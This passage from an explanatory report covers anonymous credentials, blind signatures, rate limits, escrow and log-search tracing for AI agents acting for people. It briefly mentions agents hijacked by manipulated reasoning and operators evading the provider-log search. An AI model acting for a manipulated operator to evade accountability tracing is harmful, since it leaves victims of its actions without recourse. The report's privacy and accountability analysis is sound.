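where H is a hash function. Suppose the result is 9f2c for the job board and e07a for the clinic. The agent gets 9f2c every time it returns to the job board, so the job board can ban it by adding 9f2c to a block list. If the job board and the clinic compare records, they find no shared identifier, and neither can work backwards from its own value to the secret. The secret has to be long, though. If it were a four-digit PIN, the two services could try all 10,000 and find the one that produces both values.

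A banned agent could choose a new secret, so a ban works only if somebody ensures that each customer has just one. The European Union's digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold a government-issued credential, don't yet ensure this. They must generate a separate pseudonym for any service that requests one, but *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) points out that the current design also lets users delete a pseudonym and get another for the same service.

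An issuer could prevent this by holding Ana's secret and calculating her pseudonyms itself. Her agent would then have to request each one, so the issuer would learn that she uses a job board, a clinic and a letting site, and could link 9f2c to e07a. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design that divides this knowledge between two government bodies. One checks a person's identity and stores their name with a reference number, while the other records which agents belong to that number but doesn't have the name. Services receive only a credential stating that the agent is "bound to a verified principal". However, all of a person's agents share the number, so the second body can still combine them into one nameless profile.

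Palakodety proposes that people generate their own identifiers and register only a hash that commits them to the whole set, so the registry would never see the identifiers. Ana could later prove that an identifier belongs to some registered set that nobody has blocked, without revealing which set. But she would choose which identifier to show, so a job board that had banned one could unknowingly admit her under another. The job board could enforce its ban only if her agent had to prove that it calculated its pseudonym from her registered secret and the job board's name. Anonymous credentials, described below, make that proof possible.

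### Signing a token without seeing it

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a value without seeing it. David Chaum invented the method in the early 1980s for digital payments.

The issuer publishes N = 33 and e = 3, and keeps d = 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and again keeping the remainder after division by 33, which gives back the original number.

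1. The agent picks a random message, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer calculates 7⁷ mod 33 = 28 and returns 28.
3. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14. This works because the issuer's signature turned the factor 2³ into 2²¹, which leaves a remainder of 2.
4. Anyone can check that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

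The finished token is the pair (5, 14), but the issuer saw only 7 and 28, which also fit other tokens. Another agent that chose the message 2 and the blinding factor 26 would also have sent 7, because 2 × 26³ leaves a remainder of 7. Its token would have been (2, 29). When (5, 14) turns up at a service, the issuer therefore can't tell which request produced it, no matter how much computing power it has.

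Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7, so real keys are much larger. N is commonly 2,048 bits, or more than 600 decimal digits. Real systems also hash and pad the message before signing it. Otherwise, a customer with two tokens could forge a third by multiplying them. The signatures on 5 and 2 are 14 and 29. They multiply to 406, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 33, and 10 is a valid signature on 5 × 2 = 10.

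### How Privacy Pass uses these tokens

Privacy Pass is a system of anonymous tokens that began in 2018 to spare Tor users from repeated CAPTCHAs. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes the standard version, which separates the issuer from an "attester" that checks whether a customer qualifies for tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) suggests that AI companies act as attesters for their own agents. Ana would log in to her agent's provider, which might let the agent collect 100 tokens an hour. The letting site would accept a token if the signature was valid and nobody had used that token there before. It would learn that the request came from some customer within the limit, but not which one.

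Even if the attester, the issuer and the letting site pooled their records, they couldn't identify Ana from the token's value, though they might from their other records. The attester knows who collected tokens and when, and the letting site knows when each token arrived and from which network address. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect users to trust the attester not to share what it knows, and say that some deployments also need a service such as Tor to hide network addresses.

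Apple's Private Access Tokens, which let the owners of Apple devices skip CAPTCHAs, rely more heavily on this separation. According to Mozilla's *PACT Anonymous Credentials for the Web* (2026), the issuer and the attester, the party that vouches for the device, could track users if they colluded. An AI company acting as the attester wouldn't need to collude, because it already processes the pages its agents read. The tokens would help protect Ana from tracking by the letting site, but her agent's provider could still track her.

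Privacy Pass is already widely used. Mozilla reports that Apple uses it for its private AI servers, Chrome for hiding users' network addresses, and the search company Kagi for private searches. However, its single-use tokens have drawbacks for agents. Issuing 1,000 tokens of the common type takes about half a megabyte of messages, by Cloudflare's figures. An agent can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could match the two uses. The issuer also can't cancel one customer's tokens without replacing its key, which cancels everyone's.

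Porcelli proposes combining these tokens with the European wallet. A person would show the wallet to an issuer once per period and receive a fixed number of tokens, which the person or an agent could spend. If a site accepted three issuers that each gave out 50 tokens, one person could open at most 150 sessions there in a period. This limit assumes one pseudonym per person at each issuer, which the wallets don't yet enforce. The website software could run today, but the scheme also needs the wallets, which member states must provide by December 2026, and an issuer registered under rules that apply from 24 December. Even then, sites couldn't ban anyone for a whole period, because a site receives only tokens that never repeat, and the issuer can see people collecting tokens but not what they do with them.

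### Proving one fact from a credential

A blind token proves only that the issuer signed it. An ordinary signed credential can list facts about Ana, but its signature is a fixed number that services could match as easily as k4t9. Anonymous credentials solve both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose an agent wants to prove that it knows a secret number, 7. It has published 2⁷ mod 23, which is 13. It picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The service replies with a random challenge, 3. The agent calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 mod 23 repeat every 11 steps, so it subtracts 22 and sends 3. The service checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ mod 23, and both are 8. An agent that didn't know the 7 couldn't reliably answer an unpredictable challenge. The random 4 keeps the answer from revealing the 7.

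But the published 13 never changes, so services could still use it to track the agent. BBS signatures, a leading method for anonymous credentials, avoid this problem. The issuer signs a list of entries, such as "bound to a verified owner", "registered nurse" and a spending limit. Each time the agent uses the credential, it scrambles the signature in a new way, proves that the scrambled version is genuine, and reveals only the entries it chooses. If it proves "bound to a verified owner" to the job board on Monday and to the letting site on Friday, the two proofs share only that fact and the issuer's public key.

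An agent can also prove that a hidden number is large enough. Suppose Ana's credential contains a limit of 100 euros and a shop charges 64. The agent proves that the difference, 36, is not negative by showing that it is a sum of certain powers of two (32 + 4), without revealing which ones. If the price were 130 euros, the difference would be −30, and no such sum would exist. The shop learns that the limit covers the price, but not what the limit is.

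*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a working system for the reverse case, in which the limit is public and the amount is private. One agent proved to another that a client's order was within the limit. Each proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check, and occupied 608 bytes. The proof doesn't establish that the hidden number is the order's true size, so the system needs separate evidence of where the number came from. Ana's spending limit doesn't have this problem if her credential's issuer has signed it.

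BBS proofs are slower than ordinary signatures. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) measured 14.7 milliseconds to make a proof for an agent's certificate and 13.8 to check it, compared with about 0.1 to check an ordinary signature. The delay would hardly matter for a task that takes an agent minutes, but it could add up for a website that receives thousands of requests a second.

Compatibility is a bigger obstacle than speed. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) notes that everyone involved must support a special kind of elliptic curve to use BBS. A newer method makes similar proofs from ordinary credentials, such as digital driving licences, in under two seconds on a phone, but each proof is a few hundred kilobytes. Porcelli reports that the European reference wallet app doesn't enable this method. The BBS standard is also unfinished. W3C's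 *CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026), the minutes of a standards meeting, records that the core was stable but its pseudonym feature was still under discussion.

Several proposals would give such credentials to agents. With *Binding Agent ID* (2025), for example, an agent could prove that its owner is over 18 or not under sanctions without naming the owner. These proofs don't show how the agent is currently behaving. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that no such credential can show whether someone has manipulated the agent's reasoning, so a hijacked agent could still produce a valid proof.

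### Limiting use without keeping a history

Unlinkable proofs make spending limits harder to enforce. Ana's agent could prove to two shops that it may spend up to 100 euros, then spend 64 euros at each, and neither shop would notice that it had exceeded her limit. There are two main ways to enforce a limit without identifying her.

One is to attach a numbered tag to each use:

tag = H(secret, service's name, period, *i*)

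For each request, the agent calculates a tag from a secret that the issuer has signed and a number *i* from 1 to the limit. The agent proves that it calculated the tag correctly, without revealing the secret or *i*. If the limit is 100 requests an hour, the job board receives up to 100 tags that look unrelated. To send another request that hour, the agent would have to repeat a tag, and the job board would reject it. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) use this type of method.

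With a limit of one, the agent has a single tag for each service in each period. This tag is a pairwise pseudonym that the issuer never sees and the agent can't replace during the period, so it solves the earlier problem with bans. A longer period allows longer bans but also lets the service link more of the agent's activity. If the period is a month, the job board can ban Ana's agent for up to a month, but it can also link everything the agent does there in that time.

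The other way is to store a hidden balance in the credential, as Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) do. Ana's credential might start with 100 credits, one for each euro. When her agent spends 64, the shop checks that the balance is high enough and returns a new credential with 36 left, without learning either balance. The agent can't buy anything else until it receives the new credential. Cloudflare has published a demonstration in which an agent receives three credits and spends them to fetch a pizza menu.

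Cloudflare benchmarked ARC, ACT and ordinary Privacy Pass tokens. The ARC and ACT figures are for a credential that allows up to 1,000 uses.

| Method | Issuer's time | Agent's time per use | Service's time per use | Data the agent sends per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA token | 2.69 ms for each token | Almost none | 0.04 ms | 300 bytes |
| ARC | 1.35 ms for the credential | 0.74 ms | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
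| ACT | 0.25 ms for the credential | 2.25 ms, including the update | 1.79 ms | 1,867 bytes |

An issuer would need 2.69 seconds to sign 1,000 blind RSA tokens but only about a thousandth of a second to issue one ARC credential. However, services take longer to check ARC credentials. In their current form, ARC and ACT also require the issuer and the service to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at websites that use Cloudflare.

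### Proposals for agents, and how far they have got

In May 2026 Mozilla, Cloudflare, Chrome's developers and others began sketching a system called PACT at a workshop. A company that already knows Ana, such as one that sells her a subscription, would give her browser an endorsement. When she visited a new site, the browser would exchange the endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance. The site would learn that the endorsement came from one of the companies it trusts, but not which one. It could reduce the balance after suspicious requests or increase it after good behaviour.

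Ana's agent could use her credential, and she would lose access if it misbehaved. Or the agent's operator could endorse its own agents. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the underlying design and notes that a site can't tell from the credential alone whether Ana or her agent is visiting.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply the design to automated visitors in general. Their system can limit each bot's requests and admit only bots that meet certain conditions, but it can't support lists of banned bots or audits of what a particular bot did. They consider this limitation a deliberate choice, because it also stops websites from discriminating against individual bots. The system therefore does only some of what accountability requires.

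None of these agent proposals is close to general use. Mozilla says that PACT still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis, and Rescorla and Barnes have found an apparent flaw in the MoLE drafts. In one version, the tag that prevents a visitor from using an endorsement twice doesn't seem to include the service's name. Porcelli explains that without the name, the tag would either identify the visitor across sites or limit the visitor to one site per period. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE but not a working group. ARC had the support of a working group, but its specification, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), expired in September, and the IETF now lists it as dead.

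### A perfect credential that only four people could have used

An anonymous credential hides its owner only among people who could have made the same proof. Suppose an issuer has 40,000 users, including Ana, and its cryptography is flawless. A staffing agency's website requires her agent to prove three facts before showing jobs. The shares below are invented, and each applies to the people who fit all the earlier rows.

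| Fact proved | Share of the remaining users who fit | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| Has a credential from this issuer | All | 40,000 |
| Registered nurse | 1 in 250 | 160 |
| Qualified in dialysis | 1 in 10 | 16 |
| Lives in Ana's city | 1 in 4 | 4 |

The proof reveals only these facts, but they provide 13.3 of the 15.3 bits needed to single out one user, which narrows the candidates to four nurses. A manager at Ana's hospital who saw the agency's records might recognise all four from a public register.

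The agency could also link many of her visits. Suppose Ana's agent visits nine times in a month and the other three nurses' agents visit once each. Any one of the 12 visits then has a three in four chance of being hers. If the agency guesses that the same person made any two visits, it will be right for 36 of the 66 possible pairs. With 40,000 equally active users and no other information, the same guess would almost always be wrong.

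Until it applied for a particular job, Ana's agent could prove only that she is a nurse, which would leave 160 people she could be. A larger issuer would also help. If it had 4 million users and the same proportion of nurses and of people matching each of the other two facts, 400 people would fit all three.

Even a credential with no personal facts can reveal something about its owner through its issuer. Porcelli notes that if each European country had its own issuer, every token would show which country its owner came from. PACT's method of hiding the issuer fails if a site trusts only one issuer. A dishonest issuer could also sign each customer's credentials with a different key, which would identify the customer whenever a service checked the signature. Agents can prevent this by accepting only keys that the issuer has published for everyone. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers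 refuse to use a credential until enough other people hold the same kind.

### Matching by time

Timing can undo a blind signature's protection. Suppose 50,000 agents collect tokens from an issuer in a week, but only three do so in the ten seconds before a visit to the clinic. If the clinic knows that the visitor had just fetched a token, it can narrow the 50,000 candidates to three by comparing records with the issuer. Agents can avoid this by collecting tokens well before they need them. Porcelli recommends this even though a dishonest site that receives a stored token can spend it at another site.

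A site can also create the pattern deliberately. In the MoLE design, a new visitor may have to obtain a credential before answering a site's request for one, so a slow reply suggests that the visitor has just received it. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that a site could lengthen the process for one visitor to make the delay easier to recognise. They suggest that browsers set a time limit and not present a new credential that takes longer than that to obtain.

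### Banning people and stopping them from lending credentials

Revocation is difficult because a service has to cancel the credential of someone it can't identify. With ACT, the service can refuse to return a new credential after a bad request. But fraud may become obvious only after many harmless-looking requests, and by then the service can't tell which current credential belongs to the culprit. Cloudflare considered adding a similar cancellation step to ARC. The agent would have to finish its request to one site before starting another, and a cancellation by one site would apply at every site. A tag that stays the same at one service makes bans easier, but it also lets that service build a history of the holder's requests. Some signature schemes let a trusted party reveal the signer later. They avoid some of these problems but give up unconditional anonymity.

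Lending is also hard to prevent. A service can't distinguish a credential that Ana lent to a stranger from one she gave to her own agent. Tying the credential to a key in her phone's security chip would make it harder to copy, but she could still let a stranger send requests through the phone. Porcelli describes how people sold access to their accounts on Idena, a network that used live tests to check that each account belonged to a different person. By May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts.

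Rate limits reduce what a borrower can do with each credential, but people can combine several. If a site lets each credential make 50 bad requests before cutting it off, someone endorsed by four companies can make 200. Rescorla and Barnes add that two people who use different sites can exchange their unused allowances. Porcelli mentions an experimental type of token that would make lending risky by letting the borrower steal the lender's secret, but that type isn't part of Privacy Pass.

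### What the credential can't hide

A credential controls only the information in the proof. As the supermarket example showed, a website can link an agent's visits from its requests, even without an identifier. If the agent runs on Ana's laptop, the website can also link visits by network address. Tor would hide the address, but websites often block or challenge Tor users.

Purchases are even harder to keep separate. Ana's agent might prove to an online pharmacy that it is allowed to spend 64 euros, without revealing her name, her spending limit or any reusable number. But it still has to give a card number and a delivery address, which link the order to her earlier ones. A collection point shared by hundreds of customers would reveal less than her home address, but the pharmacy may still need her name for the prescription.

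## Tracing an agent to its owner only after harm

Suppose an agent shows the letting site an anonymous credential and then submits a forged application. The site's operator knows that a verified customer was behind the agent, but not whom to sue. Two methods keep an agent's owner hidden in ordinary use but let an investigator find them after harm. In identity escrow, one or more trusted parties hold the link between agent and owner and disclose it only under set rules. In the other method, the investigator asks the model provider to search its logs for the agent's session, so the agent needs no persistent identifier.

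### How China's system divides the link

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (Yifan He and three co-authors, July 2026) describes an escrow system that China has built as national infrastructure. If Ana lived in China, she would register her agent as follows.

1. Ana opens an app from the State Information Center, a public body under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, which scans her face and confirms who she is.
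2. The ministry sends the Center a reference number, say R71, and confirms that it belongs to a real person. The ministry can look up Ana's name from R71, but the Center never receives the name.
3. The Center issues Ana a decentralised identifier (DID), and she installs the Center's software on her own computer. Her agent creates a pair of keys, and the Center signs a credential that ties the public key to her DID.
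4. CNNIC, the registry for China's .cn domain names, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. Services and other agents use it to find the agent.
5. When a service requires accountability, the agent uses its credential to make a fresh proof that it belongs to a verified principal. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

Ana has her face scanned only once. Any agent she adds later needs only its own key and credential. A company registers in a similar way, but the system checks it against the national register of organisations.

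| Who | What they hold | What they don't have |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry | R71 and Ana's name | Any record of her agents |
| State Information Center | R71, her DID, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location online | R71 and her name |
| Letting site | The agent's address and a record of each proof | R71, her DID and her name |

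To trace the forged application, a legal authority would first compel the Center to disclose the agent's reference number, then compel the ministry to look it up. Only the legal authority would see both answers. The letting site couldn't take either step itself, so a defrauded landlord would have to persuade the authorities to open a case. He et al. accept this drawback because any way for private parties to obtain a name would also be open to companies that wanted to identify their customers.

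This division protects Ana. A hacker who stole the Center's records would get agents without names, and a corrupt ministry employee could look up names but not agents. If one agency held both sets of records, either of them could expose her.

### Who built it, and whether it has launched

Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that runs it. The other authors work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the body that manages China's register of organisations. According to *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024), Red Date also developed an earlier identity system with a company that the police ministry owns. Yifan He and colleagues disclose their interests and advise readers to take them into account.

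They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but no report of the launch seems to have appeared by early December. Two similar Chinese projects did start in those months, though neither is the system with two separate halves. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reported that a state research academy's network for agent identities began trial operation in Xiamen on 18 September, after an earlier start in Beijing. In October, IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reported that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud had put online a platform that ties agents' identities to domain names.

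Outsiders can't inspect or reproduce that system, so the only evidence about how it works is its builders' description. He and colleagues say that its mechanisms work in internal tests. They promise to publish how often authorities trace an agent, if the government allows it. They warn that a count of zero could mean either that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone uses it yet.

### Whether only tracing carries legal force

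He and colleagues base the design on the claim that only tracing a harmful action to a definite person or company carries legal force. They compare tracing with observing what agents do, giving them public reputations, and preventing harmful actions. Even a complete record of an anonymous agent committing fraud doesn't identify a defendant. Customers can use a bad reputation to avoid an agent, but it doesn't compensate those the agent has already harmed. Preventive measures can't stop every harmful action.

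This argument is convincing for lawsuits and prosecutions, which need a defendant, but less so for compensation, because a deposit or an insurer can repay a victim without anyone learning the offender's name. Prevention and bans also matter more than lawsuits to a site that receives thousands of small abuses, none worth a court case. He and colleagues limit their claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud and breach of contract, and regard the other approaches as complementary.

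But He and colleagues concede that their design weakens those other approaches. If the job board blocks an agent, its owner can register a new one, and the job board can't tell that the same person has returned. The Center can link the two agents because they share a reference number, and it can cut off all of the owner's agents without learning the owner's name. It may do this only at the formal request of an authorised government agency. The researchers haven't settled which agencies may ask, or how a person could appeal.

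Tracing works only if the agent presented a proof, and even then it leads to whoever registered the agent, who may be standing in for the real owner. Because the face check happens only once, one willing person can register any number of agents for somebody else. China already has a market for identity checks passed on another person's behalf. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a police case in which suspects bought large numbers of accounts that people had verified in their own names, then resold them to fraud gangs abroad.

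### Who should hold the link

He and colleagues compare their state-held design with two others. In a user-held design, such as the European wallet, people keep their own credentials and decide what to disclose. This offers the most protection from the state, but an offender can refuse to identify themselves. It may also be impractical for a person to decide what an agent should disclose in each of thousands of interactions.

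In a threshold design, several bodies each hold a share of a key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal an owner's name. Suppose the key is 7, and its creator draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three bodies the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. But a body with only one point can draw a line from it to any number on the axis, so every key remains possible. Real schemes do this with remainders and very large numbers, and can let the bodies decrypt a single name together without ever assembling the key.

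He et al. would choose between the user-held and state-held designs based on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They would have the state hold the link if companies are the greater danger, since companies can't see it there, and have users hold their own credentials if the state is. The case for escrow is stronger when an action has more serious legal consequences. But He et al. advise "do not deploy escrow here" if the courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing.

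He and colleagues decline to say whether China passes this test, saying that the answer requires a legal analysis outside their expertise. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026), a statement about new rules for a national digital identity system, argues that the rules will probably erode what remains of online anonymity. It adds that Chinese authorities already use digital systems to restrict speech and monitor human rights defenders. This is an advocacy group's assessment of digital identity in general, but it concerns the condition on which He and colleagues make their design depend.

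They also concede that a threshold design would resist abuse better than theirs. They didn't use one because the police ministry's identity service already returns reference numbers, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding that service. That is a reason of convenience, and their other objections are stronger. A national threshold scheme would need several institutions to manage and replace keys, and a legitimate investigation could stall if too few of them were available. The government would probably also appoint all the bodies that held shares, so the scheme would require several officials to cooperate without ensuring that they were independent.

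### How much privacy the Chinese design provides

The division between the two agencies rests on law and procedure, and no technical control stops an authority from compelling both to disclose their records without good reason. If the law permitted bulk requests, the authority could obtain the Center's list of agents and the ministry's list of names, then use the reference numbers to match every agent to a name. He and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their design.

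Because Ana's agents all share R71, the Center can also combine them into one profile, and a single request to the ministry would then put her name on it. Giving each agent a different reference number would prevent this. He et al. mention that option but point out that it would make cutting off or tracing all of one person's agents harder.

Attribution becomes less precise when an agent creates sub-agents. Sub-agents that use the parent's copy of the Center's software also use the parent's key, so a proof or signature doesn't show which of them made it. If one of Ana's sub-agents sent a forged application, investigators could trace it to the group but not to the sub-agent responsible. Any service could also link the group's requests to one another.

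The agent's address creates the most familiar problem. He and colleagues concede in their threat analysis that the agent's identifier is public and the same at every service, so services that pool their records can match them. The job board, the clinic and the letting site could therefore link Ana's errands, just as they could with k4t9. The concession contradicts their description of the architecture, where they write that the agent has no persistent pseudonym "that could be correlated across contexts".

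He and colleagues reply that the combined profile would describe an agent and never name its owner. But they acknowledge that an agent's errands can reveal its owner, for example when Ana's agent books one household's appointments at the clinic. The proofs do hide the link between separate agents from the services, because they leave out Ana's DID. If she registered a different agent for each service, the three services would see three unrelated addresses. She would have to register each agent separately, and the Center could still link them all.

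An address that stays the same everywhere helps other agents find Ana's agent, but the letting site only needs to answer the agent's requests. The system could let agents use a pairwise pseudonym for such visits and reserve the public address for agents that receive messages. Investigators could still trace the pseudonym if the Center had a record of it.

All of this matters less if people can decline to register. Under present law they can, although services may refuse agents without a proof. According to He and colleagues, the system's appropriateness would need to be reconsidered if registration became compulsory. By July 2026 officials had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under a separate national standard, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese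 standards, reports that the standards administration plans to make the code standards mandatory after trials. Compulsory registration through a service like the police ministry's would exclude people whose faces the scan failed to recognise.

### Signing as a member of a group

Group signatures offer escrow without a fixed public identifier. An issuer enrols many members, each with their own signing key, and publishes one key that can check all their signatures. If Ana's agent signed a request this way, the letting site could confirm that a member had signed it, but couldn't tell which one or link it to the same member's other signatures. A designated party called the opener has a key that reveals who made a given signature.

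The clinic and the letting site could therefore keep evidence for a later investigation without holding matching values. Opening one signature also discloses less than a trace in the Chinese system, where the first step produces R71, which connects all of Ana's agents. The opener would learn that Ana's agent had sent the forged application, but not automatically which other signatures were hers.

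An opener who holds the whole key could secretly identify the signer of every signature. According to He et al., Camenisch and Lysyanskaya suggested dividing a similar power among several parties in 2001. In 2006 Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath designed a version for anonymous internet use in which several parties had to cooperate and only the police learned the name. He et al. consider this the earlier work closest to their own aims. They also cite later research that treats a dishonest opener as an attacker and requires proof that nobody can falsely attribute an action to an innocent member.

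Group signatures alone don't let the job board recognise an agent it has banned, so the board would also need a pairwise pseudonym. Like anonymous credentials, group signatures protect Ana only if the group is large.

### Changing certificates in connected cars

Engineers faced the same conflict when they designed radio messages to help cars avoid collisions. A connected car broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second. It signs each message so that other cars can verify that it comes from a genuine vehicle, but if the car always used the same certificate, someone with roadside receivers could track its movements.

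The American design gives each car a supply of short-lived certificates to switch between. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes how the design divides knowledge among several organisations. One knows which car requested certificates but can't read them, while another signs the certificates without knowing which car will receive them. Two others each contribute half of a hidden value in every certificate. If a car sends false warnings, the organisations can cooperate to publish information that lets other cars recognise and ignore all its remaining certificates. Cars can therefore reject a repeat offender without learning who owns it. The job board can't do this with an ordinary group signature.

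But the messages can reveal that two certificates belong to the same car. A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) moves only 3 metres between messages. If it changes certificates between two of them, a listener receives the last message with the old certificate and then the first with the new one, sent at the same speed from 3 metres further along the same lane, which is closer than another car is likely to be.

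Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues (2010) found in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* that someone who could receive all the messages in an area could reconstruct long journeys for most of the vehicles there, even though the vehicles changed their identifiers. This assumes a powerful observer, since a single roadside receiver would pick up messages from only a short stretch of each journey. A car could make tracking harder by not sending messages while it changes certificates, but other cars rely on those messages to avoid a crash.

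An agent can usually wait until it finishes an errand before changing its identifier. If Ana's agent changed its identifier halfway through a search for flats, the letting site could link the two halves because the second continued where the first stopped. Changing between errands would give the site less evidence for linking them, although the details of the errands might still match.

### Finding the agent in its model provider's logs

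Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace unregistered agents. Most capable agents send what they read to a model provider, which can log it under a customer's account. To find the right account, an investigator puts something distinctive where the agent will read it.

Suppose an agent keeps sending forged applications to the letting site, and the site reports it to an authorised investigator. The trace then has four steps.

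1. The investigator has the site include an unusual reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in its next reply. The site notes when the agent receives it.
2. The investigator sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating model provider.
3. Each provider searches for the code in what its customers' agents sent to the model during that window.
4. A provider that finds a match reviews it. It can warn the customer or suspend the account itself, or give the result to the investigator for legal action.

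The provider runs the search, so the investigator doesn't read other customers' sessions. The amount of work depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log. If the investigator can't contact the agent directly, they have to predict where it will go next and place the code there. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone.

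Some past actions may also be traceable. Chocron and colleagues count a piece of text as distinctive if it is long enough and nobody else's session contains it during the window. If the letting site had sent each applicant a long random receipt number, and the forger's agent had read its own, a provider that still had the log could search it for that number weeks later. Services that already issue such numbers wouldn't need to plan ahead.

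### How reliable the search was

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when they reached the model. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they placed in conversations and in the web pages of a simulated hacking exercise. But some agents shorten or summarise a page before the model sees it, which can remove the codes. Codes in the visible text generally survived this better than codes in hidden parts of the page. When a language model extracted the text first, the best eight of the 30 types of code survived more than 60 per cent of the time.

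For agents that might alter or remove a code, the researchers used combinations of ordinary properties, such as the topic and tone of a message or the layout of a page. Each property may be common on its own, but few sessions should contain most of a secret, randomly chosen set. A program at the provider estimates which properties are present, and the session matches if it has enough of them. The researchers tested this in three settings.

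| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Ordinary sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9 per cent | 10.6 per cent |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7 per cent | 0.23 per cent |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0 per cent | 0.20 per cent |
| Hacking exercise | 4 of 5 | 96.4 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
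| Hacking exercise | 7 of 7 | 96.9 per cent | 1.8 per cent |

Even small error rates matter because a provider has so many innocent customers. Suppose 50,000 conversations are active in the window and one of them is the offender's. Requiring three of five properties to match would wrongly flag about 750 conversations. Requiring six of nine would wrongly flag about 100, but it would miss the offender's conversation one time in five. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for someone to review.

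A repeat search could shorten the list. If the investigator reached the same agent again with a new set of properties, and the errors in the two searches were independent, only 0.2 innocent conversations on average would match both times. The offender's conversation would match both times in about 62 per cent of cases. But the errors may not be independent, because a customer whose conversations naturally contain many of the properties could match repeatedly.

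The hacking exercise gives some reason for this concern. On average, the program detected 6.3 of its 28 possible properties in an ordinary session, or about 22 per cent. If the properties occurred independently, roughly 1 per cent of ordinary sessions would contain at least four of five properties chosen at random. The measured rate was 3.6 per cent, perhaps because some properties tend to occur together.

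The tests also differed from a provider's real logs. A small language model wrote the conversations. In the web and hacking tests, the marked sessions were longer than the ordinary ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The hacking exercise had only 150 ordinary sessions for measuring errors, but Chocron and colleagues had large samples for the other two settings, with about 180,000 ordinary conversations and 200,000 web pages.

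An operator who tries to evade the search can make it less reliable, especially in conversations. But the properties are part of the information the agent needs, so in the tests evasion also made the agents worse at their own work. Exact codes offer no such protection against evasion and suit cases where the operator has nothing to hide, such as when a faulty agent floods a website with requests.

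### When there is no log to search

The method fails if the provider has deleted the log, never kept one, or refuses to search. It also fails if the investigator asks the wrong companies. The victim often doesn't know which model the agent uses, so the investigator has to ask every likely provider. Chocron and colleagues also count companies that host open models for customers as providers, which widens the search. They assume that providers answer honestly, and exclude providers that are protecting a customer or have been hacked.

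The method cannot trace an agent whose model runs on its operator's own computer, because no outside company has a log. In December 2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so a capable offender can choose to run one locally. Escrow has a similar gap for unregistered agents, but a service can refuse them before any harm occurs, whereas a log search can begin only after somebody has noticed the agent.

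Even a successful search leads only to a customer account, which may be stolen or contain little more than an email address and a payment card.

With log search, Ana doesn't need another identifier, but the search relies on the provider's logs of her errands, which reveal far more than k4t9 does. If governments required providers to keep logs for longer for investigators to search, a hacker or a later government could learn more about her life. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping only a hash of each long code that its customers' agents read, along with the account and the time. Investigators could then search for an exact code but not for a combination of properties, and Chocron and colleagues haven't tested this approach.

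### Who may ask, and how anyone would notice misuse

Chocron and colleagues propose that only an accountable organisation acting for the victims could search for an agent's owner. This could be the police, an online platform's abuse team or a company that runs internet infrastructure. The provider would check who was asking and whether they had a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep a record of each one. More organisations could trace an owner than in the Chinese system, where only legal authorities can. A platform could act within minutes, but it also has commercial reasons to learn who its visitors are.

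The method could identify someone whose agent only read a page as easily as someone whose agent caused harm. An official could put a code on a page that explains how to join a strike, then ask providers whose agents had read it. Every match could be correct, so a provider also has to check what the agent is alleged to have done. It could demand an incident report and evidence that the agent in the report is the one that received the code.

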